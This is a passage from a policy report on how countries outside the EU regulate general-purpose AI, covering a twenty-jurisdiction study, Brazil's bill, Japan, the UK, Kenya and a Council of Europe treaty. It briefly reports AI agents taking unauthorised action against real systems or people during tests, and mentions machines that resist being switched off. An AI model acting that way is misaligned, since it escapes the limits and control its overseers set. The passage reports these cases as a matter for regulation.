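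The orders he seeks could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its agents during tests, before there is any product for the EU to regulate. The AI Office in Brussels can also compare the figure of more than 80 incidents with the number OpenAI gave in reply to the office's questions.

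## Brazil, Japan and other countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer at home. California can regulate what OpenAI does in its own laboratories, while Brazil, Japan and Kenya can regulate only what the company supplies to them and how people there use it. The EU has much the same problem, so its Act could serve as a model for these countries. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that others could learn a lot from the EU's rules even as many countries moved away from hard regulation. So far, other countries have addressed the same subjects as the Act but have seldom adopted its binding duties on model developers.

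### A study of twenty jurisdictions

The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Their sample covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, France and Germany in Europe; Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas; Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria in Africa; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates in Asia; and Australia. They chose these partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising to the rest of the world.

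The researchers included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or addressed a risk specific to such AI, such as loss of control. They recorded each relevant section as one provision and noted who had the duty, when it applied and how binding it was. A language model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded an absence. This produced 382 provisions and 205 absences in four areas.

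| Area | What it covers | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society | Public authorities, not companies, have the duty in 46% of provisions |
| Evaluation and verification | Testing a model, or checking claims about it | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways of detecting breaches | 127 bans: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes |
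| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions, of which three set both a deadline and a penalty or other consequence |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these, with 26 and 18 respectively. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although EU law binds France and Germany directly.

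Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and fifteen of them rely on a verbal description or on the kind of content a model produces. According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger, such as training compute, and a power to designate models. It is doubtful that South Korea has the designation power, because its safety article does not allow the ministry to add a model below the threshold.

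Bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. No ban in the sample specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies. Most bans deal with manipulation, child safety or human rights, where countries can extend existing criminal or online-safety laws, but few countries have an existing law on machines that resist being switched off.

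According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A later chapter contradicts this by counting Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement. The summary seems more accurate, because Article 30 mainly supports voluntary certification, which companies are only asked to try to obtain.

Schwab and colleagues caution that they built their definitions and four areas partly from the EU Act, so the EU's high coverage reflects the framework's origin as well as the law's content. The framework also leaves out laws that deal with AI in general. A country that copied only the EU's high-risk rules might hardly appear in the figures, so the study is a better guide to the spread of the Act's duties for general-purpose models than to the spread of the whole Act. It shows fairly clearly that other jurisdictions have taken up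 the EU's high-risk category, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024, is one of the closest foreign counterparts to the EU Act. It would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk ones more strictly and set separate rules for general-purpose and generative AI. Schwab and colleagues found that the bill would require providers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents.

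Unlike the EU Act, the Brazilian bill has no compute threshold, so a developer would have to work out from a written description whether the rules for general-purpose AI apply to it. The bill also leaves the deadline for incident reports to sector regulators, who have not set one. It is stricter on copyright because it would require AI developers to pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), whereas the EU Act requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

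The fines follow Brazil's data protection law rather than the EU's AI Act. The Senate's text limits them to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation. For a developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine for breaching its obligations on general-purpose models is more than sixty times the Brazilian ceiling.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since early 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still writing their version and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). An agreement matters because the Senate reviews any changes the Chamber makes. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported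 a further delay until after the October elections. By 1 October deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In early December, after the elections, there was still no sign of a vote.

Brazil's 18 binding provisions therefore come from a criminal law, an electoral court's resolution and a resolution of the council that governs the courts. The council's resolution requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrections. This requirement is one of only three provisions in the sample that set both a deadline and a consequence, and the other two are the EU's. But none of these Brazilian provisions binds the company that trained the model. The council's resolution applies to courts that use AI, and the electoral rules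 apply to people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, contains no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice. The government worried that Japanese companies and consumers were slow to adopt AI, and it thought existing laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, could deal with most harms. Schwab and colleagues record no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI. They do not count the Act among Japan's instruments, presumably because it concerns AI in general.

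Japan may be less permissive than this suggests. A Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The government also uses its purchasing power. A guideline from June 2026 requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets on testing, with a check before release and another after a major update of the model. A developer that ignored the guideline would break no law, but it could lose government contracts. These pressures work on companies that want to sell to the Japanese state or stay on good terms with it. They would work less well on a foreign developer that offered only a consumer chatbot.

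The United Kingdom has expertise in testing frontier models, which Japan's system does not depend on. The UK's AI Security Institute tests these models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. It also measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, known as human uplift. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

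However, no statute gives the institute a right to test anything, so it examines only the models that companies choose to submit. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law existed when Schwab and colleagues finished their search in July 2026. All twelve of the UK's binding provisions are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

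Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's institute lacks that legal authority. If it found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it could tell the developer and publish its findings, but it could not order the developer to fix the model. The AI Office could order a fix, though it has far less experience of testing.

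### Bills that have not become law

Some of the most demanding draft AI laws come from countries with small AI industries. Kenya's AI bill, published in February 2026 and still in committee that summer, would require providers to assess risks before release, create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and set up a system for accrediting outside auditors. It is a more serious attempt than a 2023 bill to license work on AI and robotics, which critics thought lacked effective enforcement, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026).

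Nigeria's 2025 bill on the digital economy also provides for accredited auditors and requires providers to carry out assessments and evaluations. It contains no bans on general-purpose AI and no duty to report incidents.

Chile's government proposed its AI bill in 2024, and a later substitute text followed the EU Act closely. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that academics, companies and civil society groups opposed this text at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either, and both Chilean experts consulted expected the bill to go no further in its present form.

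Chile achieved one of the EU's results with a recommendation, which is much easier to issue than a law. Its consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and although industry resisted at first, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. But the recommendation worked on local businesses that the agency already supervised, and it asked little of them.

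Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to be more ambitious in regulating AI, but they cannot tell from their data. If so, one possible reason is that a government with no developers of its own has little to lose by drafting strict rules for foreign ones. That would not explain whether it can pass and enforce them.

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, before the EU Act became law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request. Since then Canada has concentrated on research and on expanding its safety institute. A Canadian expert did not expect the government to return to a general AI law, because its priority is commercial use. The expert also had a low opinion of Canada's voluntary code, because the major frontier developers have not signed it. South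 Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 and is the only jurisdiction in the study with no relevant provision.

Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which were outside the study's sample, have gone further than these countries. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one the following month. Both laws are in force and sort AI systems by level of risk, as the EU does. This suggests that the EU's approach to risky uses still has some appeal as a template. The study's finding about evaluation duties does not extend to either country.

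### What it takes to adopt such rules

To regulate foreign developers, a country needs a market they do not want to lose. Suppose a developer earns a profit of €8 million a year in a small country, and a new law there requires tests and reports that cost €10 million a year. The developer would do better to leave. If the country instead accepted reports the developer had already written for the AI Office, compliance might cost €200,000, and the developer would stay. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, can ask for more than Kenya, but its market is still much smaller than the EU's.

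Enforcement also requires staff who can judge a developer's answers. Even the AI Office is short of them, and poorer countries are at a further disadvantage because, as Okolo and Raji describe, large companies in richer countries draw skilled researchers away with better pay and equipment. Many governments have given responsibility for AI to existing ministries and regulators rather than create new ones. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, only 31 were created for AI. This saves time, and a financial regulator already has power over banks that use AI, but it has no power over the developer that trained the model.

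Even good testers can do little without access to a model. The EU has a legal right to demand access, while the UK relies on agreements. Any government can download and test open-weight models without permission, which covers most of the leading Chinese models but not those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Finally, a government must be willing to risk American retaliation. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Brazil is considering a separate bill that would put the largest technology companies under special competition rules. Washington calls those rules a trade barrier, according to *House to vote on Big Tech rules that Washington calls a trade barrier* (Ribeiro, 2026). On 1 December, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described growing US trade pressure. The lower house still passed the bill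 within days, according to *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026), and the Senate will decide next. So the threat of retaliation does not always stop lawmakers, at least before a bill becomes law.

Domestic politics has probably stopped more AI bills than US pressure has. Chile's bill lost domestic support, Canada's ran out of parliamentary time, and Brazil's is still pending because the two houses of Congress have not agreed on it. There is little public evidence that trade threats decided any of these cases, although a government might not admit it if they had.

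### Whether EU-style law suits poorer countries

Okolo and Raji report the objection that rules designed in Brussels fit poorer countries badly, because their societies, economies and capacity to enforce the law are different. A regulator with few staff could be unable to check whether companies meet any of the law's many requirements. The law might then burden local companies, which the regulator can reach, more than the foreign developers it was meant for.

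The rules may also focus on risks that are not these countries' main concerns. The African Union's AI strategy, which its executive council endorsed in 2024, emphasises electronic waste, pollution and data centres' water use. It also covers unemployment, unequal access to AI and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity. The EU's duties for the most capable models concentrate on risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those risks matter in Nigeria too, but its government might reasonably spend money on other problems first.

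Poorer countries may not need to repeat the EU's work. Schwab and colleagues cite a proposal by Iradukunda that these countries use the EU's Code of Practice as a source of evidence and influence. A country could keep a database of serious incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office. If Kenyan hospitals found that a model was giving dangerous advice, Kenya could send the evidence to the AI Office, which could question the developer or demand changes to a model that Kenya has no power over. Kenya could also alert the EU's panel of scientific experts.

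Other countries can also use test results, especially in the standard summaries that Christoph proposed. A finding that a model gives real help with making a pathogen holds in every country. The think tank interface expected that the Code, if it worked, would produce crucial evidence for later efforts to govern AI. Switzerland already relies on the EU to some extent. It has no rules of its own for model developers, and an expert who reviewed the study's findings attributed this to the reach of the EU Act.

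This reply is persuasive for dangers that are the same everywhere, but a foreign regulator may not see the evidence it is supposed to rely on, because the AI Office receives the full reports and developers need to publish only summaries. Some results also depend on place and language. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili or Yoruba, and a test of election manipulation in Germany is weak evidence about Kenya. Okolo and Raji point out that AI systems underrepresent the languages and cultures of poorer countries, which makes local tests more important. Local tests would still cost far less than a complete evaluation.

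A country that relies on the EU also has no say in what the EU tests or when it acts. Iradukunda concedes that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and methods in such arrangements, and that the AI Office has too few resources even for its own work. If the Office had to choose between a complaint from France and one from Kenya, it would probably start with France. But for a country with few experts and a small market, the realistic alternative is usually no supervision of frontier models. Such a country seems better off using the EU's evidence, adding a few local tests and enforcing existing law against local users than copying the whole Act.

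### The Council of Europe convention

Countries can also take on obligations by treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), the EU and 18 countries, including the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Japan, had signed it by March 2026, but none of them had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force and would then be the first binding international treaty on AI.

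The convention requires governments to assess the risks of AI to human rights and democracy, consider banning uses that are incompatible with either, and give people a way to challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their human rights. If Canada ratified it, for example, someone who lost a welfare benefit because of a faulty algorithm should have an effective remedy, even though Canada has no general AI law. Governments have more freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies.

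The Council of Europe's AI convention adds almost nothing to the regulation of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found that its text mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction, and that it created no duties specific to general-purpose AI for the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it. It most closely resembles the EU Act's high-risk rules that protect people's rights. Governments outside Europe can join, but few of the poorer ones helped to write it. Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the text were Latin American, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for it as observers in 2025, after the text was final.
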